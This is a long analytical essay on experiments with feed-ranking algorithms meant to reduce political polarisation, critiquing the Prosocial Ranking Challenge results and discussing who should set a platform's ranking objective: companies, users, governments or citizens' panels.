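| Ranker | What it favours | What it does to the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Posts and comments with qualities such as reasoning and compassion | Reorders |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | The same qualities, without insults, outrage or fearmongering | Reorders |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Posts that clash with the usual picture of Democrats and Republicans | Replaces the most political fifth of posts |
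| Add News | Posts from 95 reliable news outlets | Adds up to 15%, removes nothing |
| Diverse Approval | Political posts that a model expects both parties to value | Replaces all political posts and adds more if there are few |

Jigsaw trained its classifiers on about 12,000 online comments that people had rated. Uprank Bridging takes the plain average of six scores: reasoning, personal story, affinity (a reference to shared interests or outlook), compassion, respect and curiosity. The researchers had planned to include a seventh, nuance, but dropped it when they found that it mostly detected long comments. The second Jigsaw ranker subtracts two further averages:

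score = good qualities − ½ × manipulative qualities − ½ × toxic qualities

The manipulative qualities are fearmongering, stereotyping and a combination of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation (treating someone as inferior or as an outsider). The toxic ones are toxicity, insult, threat and attacks on someone's identity.

Suppose an angry but well-argued complaint about a hospital closure averages 0.40 on the good qualities, 0.50 on the manipulative ones and 0.30 on the toxic ones. A short note thanking a librarian averages 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05. Uprank Bridging ranks the complaint first, 0.40 to 0.20. The second ranker ranks the note first, 0.15 to 0.00. In the experiment, both rankers moved posts by about 15 places in a batch of 50.

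The name "bridging" causes confusion here. Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* describes Uprank Bridging as looking for posts that people in both parties endorse, but its classifiers score only a post's text, so a post full of compassion for one side's supporters could score very well.

Challenging Stereotypes used the language model GPT-4o to find surprising posts, such as news that Texas produces more solar power than California, or a Republican defending abortion rights. It also looked for posts the reader would disagree with from sources they normally agreed with, or the other way round. Add News drew a quarter of its posts from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones, then picked those closest in topic to what the person had been seeing.

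### Diverse Approval, step by step

1. Every six hours, a program collected recent posts from a fixed list of sources. These were mostly news outlets with little political slant, civil society organisations, state governors and members of Congress, plus the sources that Challenging Stereotypes used.
2. A classifier picked out the "civic" posts, meaning those about political or social issues. On posts that people had labelled by hand, it was right 89% of the time.
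3. The language model GPT-4o-mini scored each post from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican would find it, and again for an average Democrat. A post qualified if both scores were at least 3.
4. When a participant opened a feed, the ranker replaced every civic post in the first batch with a qualifying post that the person had not yet seen. It favoured posts with a higher minimum score and took no more than one from each source.
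5. If civic posts still made up less than 15% of the batch, the ranker inserted more at random places until they did.

Step 4 applies the minimum rule to predicted scores. Suppose a governor's post on flood repairs gets 4 from both imaginary readers, a report on border crossings gets 3 and 4, and a senator's attack on the other party gets 5 and 1. The first post has a minimum of 4, so it is the most likely to appear. The second just qualifies with a minimum of 3, and the third is excluded because its minimum is 1.

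Step 5 mattered for people who saw little politics. If 5 posts in a batch of 50 were civic, the ranker replaced all five and added three more, which made 8 out of 53, or just over 15%. Most participants already saw at least that share of civic posts, so the ranker mainly replaced posts.

The team originally proposed replacing only civic posts that did *not* attract varied engagement, and using similar posts as replacements. The version in the experiment replaced all civic posts, including any that both parties would have liked. Replacements came from one pool for everybody and did not have to resemble the posts they replaced. A participant who followed a thoughtful local councillor would have lost the councillor's posts about housing from the top of the feed and might have seen a congressman's post about trade instead.

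### Results averaged over the five rankers

The polarisation index fell by 0.027 SD, which is significant at the 5% level. The thermometer gap fell by 1.5 degrees, which is significant only at the 10% level, although the paper's abstract reports both results in the same sentence. The p-value for the index (the probability of a result at least this large if the rankers had no effect) is about 0.024, so the result would not pass a strict correction for the ten primary outcomes, which requires a p-value below 0.005.

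In the two halves of the index, feelings about the other party improved by 0.025 SD and feelings about people's own party worsened by 0.028 SD. Neither change is significant by itself. Taken at face value, though, they mean that about half of the reduction came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party, which is not the aim of building bridges.

General trust in other people rose by about 1.7 points out of 100, also significant at the 5% level. Empathy for the other party, support for political violence, well-being and news knowledge did not change significantly. News knowledge fell by 0.147 SD among Republicans, but this is one of many subgroup results and might not replicate.

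People's experience of the platforms got slightly worse. The researchers asked whether, in the last two weeks, participants had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, come across something that affected them badly, or seen something "bad for the world". An index of the answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations, a result that would still be statistically significant after correcting for ten tests.

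Most of the decline came from Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that these rankers may have removed posts people valued. The last explanation doesn't fit well, because Add News removed nothing and Diverse Approval, which replaced every civic post in the batch, barely changed the index (−0.010).

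#### Whose time on X went up?

The paper's subtitle is *Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement*. The claim about engagement is based on the finding that daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Stafford objects to the subtitle because engagement fell on two of the three platforms.

These averages are supposed to cover all five rankers, but on every platform they match the paper's separate figures for the two Jigsaw rankers to within 0.001 of a minute. The averages for likes, shares and other actions also match the Jigsaw figures.

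The cause is probably how the researchers' model handles starting dates. It compares people who enrolled on the same day, on the same calendar date and at the same number of days since their treatment began. The control group had no treatment, so the researchers gave it the earliest starting date, that of the Jigsaw rankers. Most people in the other three groups started a month later, so the model has no matching controls for them and their data hardly affect the average. If that is right, the headline result on engagement mostly describes the two Jigsaw rankers, which score text. A plain average of the five separate estimates for X is a rise of 0.13 minutes instead of 0.32.

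The survey results don't have this problem, because the model for them has no such matching.

### Results for each ranker

Asterisks mark effects that are significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarisation index (SD) | Experience index (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Three platforms combined (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.26 |
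| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.06 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | +0.06 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.03 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | −0.30* |

Diverse Approval cut time on X by 0.505 minutes a day from an average of 3.02, or about 17%, while the other four rankers increased it. Combined time across the three platforms fell by 0.303 minutes a day from 8.45, or about 4%. (The combined figures are not sums of the platform figures, since the three platform averages add up to about 10.2 minutes.) Likes, shares and other actions fell by 24% on X and by 9% overall.

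The ranker closest to cross-group approval had an estimated effect on polarisation of −0.011 SD (standard error 0.018, 95% interval about −0.046 to +0.024), which is no clear sign of a reduction. It was also the only ranker that significantly reduced combined time. Neither half of the paper's headline applies to this ranker, so the headline is weak support for cross-group approval.

It is unclear why people spent less time on X. Missing the political posts from accounts they followed does not seem to explain it, because Challenging Stereotypes also replaced political posts with posts from outside sources, including some of the same sources, and time on X rose in that group. Perhaps people were bored by posts predicted to suit everybody but not by surprising ones.

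Chance may also have played a larger part than the standard error suggests. Half a minute a day across about 1,400 people is some 720 minutes, which is the same as a dozen heavy users each spending an hour less a day on X. For the results on time, the researchers used a kind of standard error that gains precision from the large number of days. It may not allow enough for how heavy users were divided among the groups by chance.

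### Why the results don't show which ranker works best

The table compares each ranker with the control group, not with the other rankers. Only Add News and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had significant results, but this does not mean that only these two rankers reduce polarisation.

The gap between Add News and Diverse Approval is 0.044 − 0.011 = 0.033 SD. Its standard error is about 0.020, estimated from the two published standard errors and the size of their shared control group. The 95% interval runs from about −0.007 to 0.073, which includes zero. If all five rankers had the same true effect, the five estimates would be spread at least this widely by chance about one time in three.

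The experiment was too small for this purpose. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge planned for about 1,500 people per ranker, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD. Asking the same people before and after the change removed much of the noise, which lowered that threshold to about 0.05 SD for Diverse Approval. But if Diverse Approval's true effect were 0.027 SD, the average for all five rankers, the experiment would have had only about a one-in-three chance of finding it significant. Even if it worked as well as Add News appeared to, the researchers would have missed the effect about one time in three.

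Stafford finds it most striking that all five estimates point towards less polarisation. If the rankers had no effect and each had been tested in an independent experiment, this would happen by chance only once in 32 tries. But all five were compared with the same control group, so if its members happened to become slightly more polarised during the election, every ranker would appear to reduce polarisation. Allowing for this raises the chance to roughly one in nine, so the agreement is mild evidence at best.

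The Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility*, an entry in a library that grades such designs, last updated in September 2026, describes the evidence for Uprank Bridging as a single null result. The same description fits Diverse Approval. This null result is a reason to withhold judgement, because the interval includes both an effect as large as the best in the table and a small increase in polarisation.

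### How well did Diverse Approval test the idea?

Stray and colleagues say they did not systematically validate GPT-4o-mini's predictions of approval. The qualifying score of 3 was the midpoint of the scale, which language models tend to give, so a post that would bore both parties might have qualified. If the scores were inaccurate, the ranker could have failed even if ranking by cross-group approval works.

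The fixed list of sources is at least as serious a limit. Political posts on a real feed come from friends, strangers and activists as well as from governors and newspapers, and a platform that ranked by cross-group approval could promote a good post by any of them. Diverse Approval considered only posts from its list, and it removed other political posts from the top of the feed. Its group therefore saw posts with higher predicted approval than the control group did, but it also saw politics from institutions instead of from accounts the platform had chosen for them. The results can't separate the effects of these two differences.

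The ranker also kept changing. Until 21 October it worked only at x.com and missed anyone who used the old twitter.com address. The team raised its minimum share of civic posts from 15% to 20% for nine days in October, then lowered it again. On 26 October they added news sources with a wider range of slants. Two days after the election they cut the maximum age of posts from five days to one, and in mid-November they started to filter out local politics. These were reasonable fixes, but the ranker changed most in the four weeks before the second survey.

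Finally, participants had little exposure to the rankers. They spent an average of under nine minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser where the researchers could change their feeds, while just over half had said that they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. The two figures were measured differently, and the second includes other apps, but the rankers probably affected only a small part of what most participants scrolled through.

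### Would a platform-wide change do more?

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects from a platform-wide change, partly because users would influence each other and people who post would have new incentives, neither of which their experiment could measure. They also expect larger effects because the change would reach phones, where most people use social media.

The point about phones is plausible, but multiplying a small estimate also multiplies its uncertainty. If a full launch doubled the effect of Diverse Approval, the estimate would be −0.022 SD, with an interval from about −0.09 to +0.05. The loss of time on X might also double.

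The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* also describes the effects of an algorithmic change as permanent and potentially compounding. But the published estimate combines the two later surveys, so it can't show whether the effect grew or shrank between November and January. There was no survey after the feeds went back to normal.

### What a fair test of observed approval would need

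The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes a small experiment that ranked posts by approval people actually gave. First, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted up, voted down or ignored 72 short posts arguing about six topics. Then another 1,000 stated their beliefs on the topics, read a feed of three posts and stated their beliefs again. One version of the feed contained posts that both liberals and conservatives had approved of.

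This feed brought the two sides' beliefs closer together only on some topics. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) calls this partial support for the idea. Three posts are far fewer than people see in a real feed, and agreeing about an issue is different from feeling warmth towards opponents. But before testing the effect on readers, the researchers found out what both sides liked, a step Diverse Approval skipped.

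A field experiment could do the same with a panel of raters. About 43 answers per party for each post would be enough to tell 10% approval from 34%. For 200 new posts a day, that comes to about 17,000 ratings a day, or 50 each from about 350 people. The raters would have to work quickly because a political post is stale within a day or so. The pool of posts should include some by ordinary users and some by accounts the participants follow, so that the ranker can keep a friend's post if both sides like it.

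The experiment would also need a third group, in addition to the control group and the group whose replacement posts had high approval on both sides. Its members would lose the same number of political posts as the high-approval group, but their replacements would be chosen at random from the same pool. Comparing these two groups would show the effect of selecting posts by approval, because their feeds would otherwise be alike. Each would need about 5,400 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 SD, assuming the same precision and dropout as in the experiment by Stray and colleagues.

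Researchers who want to change what people see on their phones need either a platform's help or a feed that runs inside its app. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* shows that people will use an assigned Bluesky feed for eight weeks. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are now building GreenEarth, open-source software for making custom feeds on Bluesky and related apps. Because Bluesky has few Republicans, their half of the ratings would be hard to collect there, and the panel might have to come from elsewhere.

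Checking the existing data would be cheaper because it needs no new participants. During the experiment the researchers recorded 196 million posts and comments that people saw and 84 million actions on them, and they know each participant's party. They had not analysed the text when they announced their results, but they expect to write at least two more papers and then release the data without names. Someone could compare how often Republicans and Democrats liked the posts that Diverse Approval inserted. If only one party liked them, the language model's scores were wrong, and the experiment was a weak test of ranking by cross-group approval.

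## What platforms would lose and who should choose the objective

Platforms sell their users' time to advertisers. In the six-month experiment, Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to cross-group approval, cut people's combined time on Facebook, X and Reddit by about 4%. Hagey and Horwitz report that advertising brought in nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion revenue in 2020. If revenue fell in proportion to time spent, a 4% loss would have cost the company more than $3 billion a year. This estimate is rough because the researchers could change feeds only on computers, and advertisers don't pay the same for every minute. But any company would want good evidence before risking that much money, and a short test can be misleading.

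### What companies have learned about engagement

Companies rank by engagement because it brings people back. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, writes that users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently have higher long-run retention than users with chronological ones. Retention measures whether people keep choosing to use a service, for example by how many open it each day. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports that Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and that a 2022 analysis found they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. It also reports that when Facebook tried a partly chronological feed, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended.

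These comparisons don't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, because the ordinary feeds also used many other signals, such as scores for a post's quality. Using those signals often reduces engagement at first. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* found that on all seven platforms it covered, a user's links to lower-quality news sources drew more engagement than the same user's links to better ones. A feed that promotes the better sources therefore loses some clicks in the short term.

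A platform may later regain the engagement it loses by changing its ranking. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos that a classifier had labelled trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks, watch time was down by 0.5%. After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group that kept the old ranking. Facebook ran the opposite test, removing many quality scores, including those meant to limit clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, they were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

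Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. On that schedule, YouTube would have rejected a change that later increased viewing, and Facebook would have concluded that its quality scores were bad for business. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, add that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in use. The expert group that wrote the report included Ovadya, Stray and Thorburn, and was convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre.

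It is much less clear that ranking by cross-group approval would pay for itself in this way. People who are disappointed by clickbait often enough will leave, but a post that makes readers despise the other party may satisfy them while harming the people they despise. A company could therefore measure retention accurately for ten years and still find little commercial reason to reduce polarisation. It might find some, because the Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' audit did not much want the political posts that engagement ranking chose for them.

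The same doubt applies to surveys, which companies already use. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey that asks randomly chosen users to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Meta corrects for differences in who answers, then uses the results to train a small addition to its main ranking model. This should bring the feed closer to what viewers want, but the survey doesn't measure how they regard anyone else.

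### Facebook's condition for a healthier feed

Facebook's leaders faced this choice in 2020. The 2018 weights came with a feature called "downstream MSI" (from "meaningful social interactions", the company's name for its engagement measure). It ranked a post higher if the program predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests, cutting this boost for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false ones, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

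Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her memo about the meeting in April 2020, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was open to a test but set a condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Hagey and Horwitz, who quote the memo, don't report how much the change would have reduced engagement. The memo is one manager's account of a conversation, but it is unusually direct evidence of how a company weighed such a change against engagement.

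In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw the ranking, said the harms of relying on engagement for sensitive subjects such as politics outweighed the benefits. So the company eventually accepted a possible loss on this one subject. By then users had asked for less politics in surveys, and the company had faced heavy criticism over the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

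### Inside the frontier

Zuckerberg's condition makes sense only for some kinds of change. The table compares four invented feeds. "Social benefit" means whatever mix of trust, accuracy and lower hostility people decide to measure.

| Feed | Minutes per person per day | Social benefit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 |
| B | 29 | 55 |
| C | 25 | 70 |
| D | 28 | 45 |

Feed B is better than D on both measures, so a company using D could switch to B and lose nothing. Economists say D lies inside the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options where improving one thing means giving up some of another. A, B and C are on the frontier. Moving from A to B adds 15 points of benefit and gives up one minute, and moving from B to C adds another 15 points and gives up four minutes.

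In its announcement of the results, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge warned against assuming that every platform is already on this frontier. The warning seems right, because companies have tried only a small share of the possible rankings, and *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* describes even the weights that would maximise retention as very hard to estimate. In the six-month experiment, for example, the ranker that favoured constructive posts and lowered toxic ones reduced the polarisation index while time on X went up. But Diverse Approval reduced time spent without a clear effect on polarisation.

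For a company at D, it hardly matters who chooses the objective, because everyone should prefer B. A company at A would lose a minute by moving to B, so someone has to decide whether the benefit is worth it. Zuckerberg's condition would allow the move from D to B, but if he considered one minute material, it would rule out the move from A to B however large the benefit.

### Companies as editors

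The best argument for leaving the choice to companies is that ranking posts is a kind of editing. Newspaper readers don't vote on the front page, and those who dislike it can buy another paper. Companies also have the data, and they can reverse a mistake within hours. In a Lawfare article, people who have long worked in and studied large platforms argue that companies don't care only about engagement, because a company that wants its platform to last also has to think about healthy connections and access to information.

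Companies can already choose a different objective, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes two smaller services that did. Sparkable, a non-profit platform, gives more visibility to posts rated highly by users who have disagreed about other subjects, which is almost purely ranking by cross-group approval. In 2023 the video service Dailymotion announced a feed that adds videos on subjects the viewer likes but with a strong or different opinion. The institute also counts this as bridging, but it is exposure diversity, since nobody on the viewer's side has to approve of the video.

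The main objection to letting platforms choose the objective is that a company answers to its shareholders and users, but a divisive feed also affects people who have never opened it. Competition adds to the problem. A platform that stops ranking by engagement and starts ranking by approval across opposing groups loses a minute of each user's time a day while its rivals lose nothing, so even an executive who wants every feed to be calmer has a reason not to go first. Users also can't switch platforms as easily as they can switch newspapers, because their friends are on the old one.

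### Users with a slider

DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, ask why companies should get to choose the objective at all. They write that Meta insisted for years that making its apps much safer would break them, but agreed to new features and settings for teenagers when it faced almost all the state attorneys general. That suggests feeds are easier to change than companies admit.

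Bluesky users can already choose other kinds of feed, such as MySky, which comes from the GreenEarth research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and Georgetown University. MySky had more than 60,000 daily users by the end of August (Stray, 2026, *GreenEarth is now MySky*). The feed was originally called GreenEarth too, but was renamed because most people thought it was about climate change.

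*Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains how MySky works. MySky collects posts from accounts a user follows, posts those accounts have liked, posts by authors or on topics the user has engaged with, and popular posts from elsewhere on Bluesky. It gives each post one score that predicts engagement and another that estimates how constructive the post is. The second score uses Jigsaw classifiers like those in the six-month experiment, adding credit for qualities such as reasoning and compassion and subtracting it for others such as scapegoating and toxicity. Users move sliders to set how much each score counts and where the posts come from.

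MySky scores text and does not yet use cross-group approval. Its makers hope eventually to consider who responds well to a post and their positions in the network. They expect the divides that matter to differ between Philadelphia, Lagos and Karachi, so a single definition of a good conversation would not suit all three.

Users can also check what the program is doing. AT Protocol's *MySky* describes a settings panel that shows the whole ranking process as it runs, and a separate feature shows why a given post appeared. In *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, Stray invites other developers to copy the code. He doesn't expect MySky to become the biggest feed, but he wants at least one open algorithm to have a substantial number of real users.

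The best argument for giving users a slider is that people know things about themselves that their clicks don't reveal. Moehring and colleagues repeat an analogy with a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. The host takes this as a request for more and refills the bowl, although the guest had meant to eat better. A slider lets users say directly what they want to see, without changing anyone else's feed.

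#### Who moves the slider?

The people who would benefit most from a calmer feed may be the least likely to choose one. Someone who enjoys attacks on the other party has little reason to install MySky, and its users had already joined a service with few Republicans. Bluesky's most-liked custom feed, according to For You's *Most Liked Custom Feed on Bluesky*, finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows what else they liked. This is nearly the opposite of ranking by cross-group approval, although we can't tell from the feed's popularity how much politics it contains.

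*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports that on most platforms, only a few percent of people use such controls, apart from following accounts. One platform increased use as much as tenfold by making the controls easier to find. Defaults have a larger effect. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on. When it was on by default, 35% left it on, nearly fifty times as many.

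Letting people describe the feed they want in plain language might help. The Next Web (2026) reported in March that a team led by Bluesky's co-founder Jay Graber had built Attie, an AI app for customising feeds. But *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* had reported that some of its experts doubted people who ignore a button would write full sentences to an assistant.

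Low uptake also does little to change what people post, as Ovadya pointed out when he objected to letting everyone pick a ranking. As an invented example, suppose a politician's attack reaches 100 of every 1,000 readers with the engagement-based feed and 20 with a constructive one, while a patient explanation reaches 50 and 80. If 1% of readers switch to the constructive feed, the attack still reaches about 99 and the explanation about 50. The explanation reaches more readers than the attack only after about 45% have switched. With figures like these, a choice that few people make can improve their own feeds but barely changes the politician's incentives. Making the constructive feed the default could change that, but then someone other than the user has to choose the default.

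### Rules made by governments

Legislation could set the objective for every large platform at once, so no company would lose users to a rival by going first. The main objection is that this would give governments influence over which speech gets attention, and a government has a motive to call its critics divisive. Legislators have mostly regulated design, disclosure and testing instead of naming an objective.

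In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their ranking systems. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person. They must undergo independent audits, and they must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" their systems create, including harm to civic discourse and elections.

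A feed ranked by cross-group approval might qualify as the option without profiling, since each post can have the same score for every reader. But a platform that calculates the score from people's reactions has to estimate their politics, and a regulator could reasonably call that profiling. Scoring posts only on their text would avoid this problem.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed another law, the Digital Fairness Act. It would let people switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026). This would change how a feed presents posts but not their order. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. The low uptake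 of existing controls supports her objection. The proposal contains nearly twenty new obligations (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026), but the European Parliament and the member states' governments had not yet taken positions on them.

American legislation has come mainly from the states. Moehring and colleagues counted more than 75 bills about social media algorithms in 35 states in 2023 and 2024. California and New York passed laws that limit the use of children's personal data to rank their feeds. A 2024 Minnesota law requires platforms to disclose how they assess quality and users' stated preferences, and how much weight they give these relative to engagement. It also requires them to disclose every product experiment on more than 1,000 users, including any harm the experiment caused. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, Meta's settlement over teenagers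 includes an option for a chronological feed.

| Kind of rule | Examples | What it could do for cross-group approval |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A feed without profiling (EU); limits on children's data (California, New York) | Restricts some engagement-based feeds without naming a replacement |
| Disclosure | Main parameters (EU); weight of quality and stated preferences (Minnesota) | Could reveal whether a platform uses such a score, and how heavily |
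| Testing | Risk assessments and audits (EU); year-long experiments, proposed by Moehring and colleagues | Could measure its costs and benefits |

None of these laws requires a platform to rank by cross-group approval. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risks comes closest to favouring it, because a platform could present such a ranking as its way of protecting civic discourse, but it could equally present a toxicity classifier.

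#### What *Better Feeds* would add

Moehring and colleagues think rules that ban personalisation or promote chronological order are misdirected. They propose that platforms disclose how they weight each signal and what measures they use to judge their product teams. To protect trade secrets, platforms would report the weights in four bands, from lowest to highest. In early 2025, only TikTok and Snap had disclosed anything about weights under the EU's rules, and both gave engagement the most weight.

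Platforms would also have to keep some users on an unchanged feed for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them. The YouTube and Facebook tests support this, since the early results of both later reversed. Even a year might be too short, because Facebook's reversal came between one month and two years. These experiments would miss effects that spread between users, unless companies changed the feeds of whole communities.

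Finally, platforms would have to offer at least one feed designed for "long-term value to users", and make it the default for children. Outside the United States, the group would make it the default for everyone. The group defines long-term value by what people want when they stop to think. The report discusses bridging as one alternative to engagement, but this definition doesn't require it. Even after careful thought, someone may want to read attacks on the other party. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' stated preferences was less hostile than Twitter's, but mostly because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side.

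#### Free speech in the United States

Moehring and colleagues wrote their proposals with the First Amendment in mind. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate and promote posts. It sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts by its own standards as protected expression. The majority also said a state may not interfere with private speech to achieve the balance of views it prefers. A law ordering platforms to favour posts that both parties like would probably be struck down for that reason.

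The Court left open how the Constitution treats algorithms that respond "solely to how users act online". Later that year a federal judge in California relied on this when he let the state's limits on children's feeds take effect. He distinguished parts of an algorithm that convey a point of view from functional parts, such as those that maximise time spent. If other courts agree, American states will find it easier to restrict engagement-based ranking than to require a replacement. A company that chose to rank posts by cross-group approval would have a good claim to constitutional protection, because it would be expressing a view about which posts deserve attention.

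Disclosure rules could also fail in court. A federal appeals court found that California probably violated the First Amendment by making companies explain their policies on categories such as hate speech. Requiring platforms to publish how much weight their ranking gives a like seems less like forcing them to state an opinion, but courts might disagree.

Some state laws could hinder ranking by cross-group approval. Florida and Texas tried to stop platforms from using algorithms to disfavour certain posts or accounts, and a minimum rule disfavours a post that one party rejects.

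### Citizens' panels

Ovadya would let the affected public decide what feeds should reward, through what he calls "platform democracy". A company or public body would invite a representative group of people, give them time to hear evidence and argue, and then act on their conclusions. Moehring and colleagues likewise suggest that platforms could ask small groups of users to work out what long-term value means and apply the answer to everyone.

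A panel suits the choice between A, B and C well. Experts can measure how much a feed reduces hostility and time spent scrolling, but they have no special authority to decide whether the reduction in hostility is worth the lost time. A panel can include people who would never open a settings menu, and its members don't lose money when others scroll less. It also gives the government of the day less direct control over the rules for political speech.

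But a panel has only as much power as the company or government that convenes it is willing to give up. If Facebook had convened one in 2020, Zuckerberg could have rejected its decision and kept his condition. A worldwide platform also has to decide which population's panel to follow. People in a small country may suffer most from a feed whose users and owners are mostly elsewhere, so one global panel could outvote them.

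Ovadya also wants bridging-based ranking, rather than engagement or chronological order, to be the default because it pushes against division. This is in some tension with letting the public choose, since most people keep the default and a panel might prefer something else. He could fairly answer that platforms need some default until the public chooses, and that the public didn't choose the current one.

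After a vote for "cross-group approval", somebody would still have to choose the groups, the action that counts as approval and the formula. Panel members could judge these choices better from sample feeds than from formulas. They might each use feeds A, B and C for a few weeks, and see year-long results for each on time spent, trust and hostility, before deciding which one everybody else should get.
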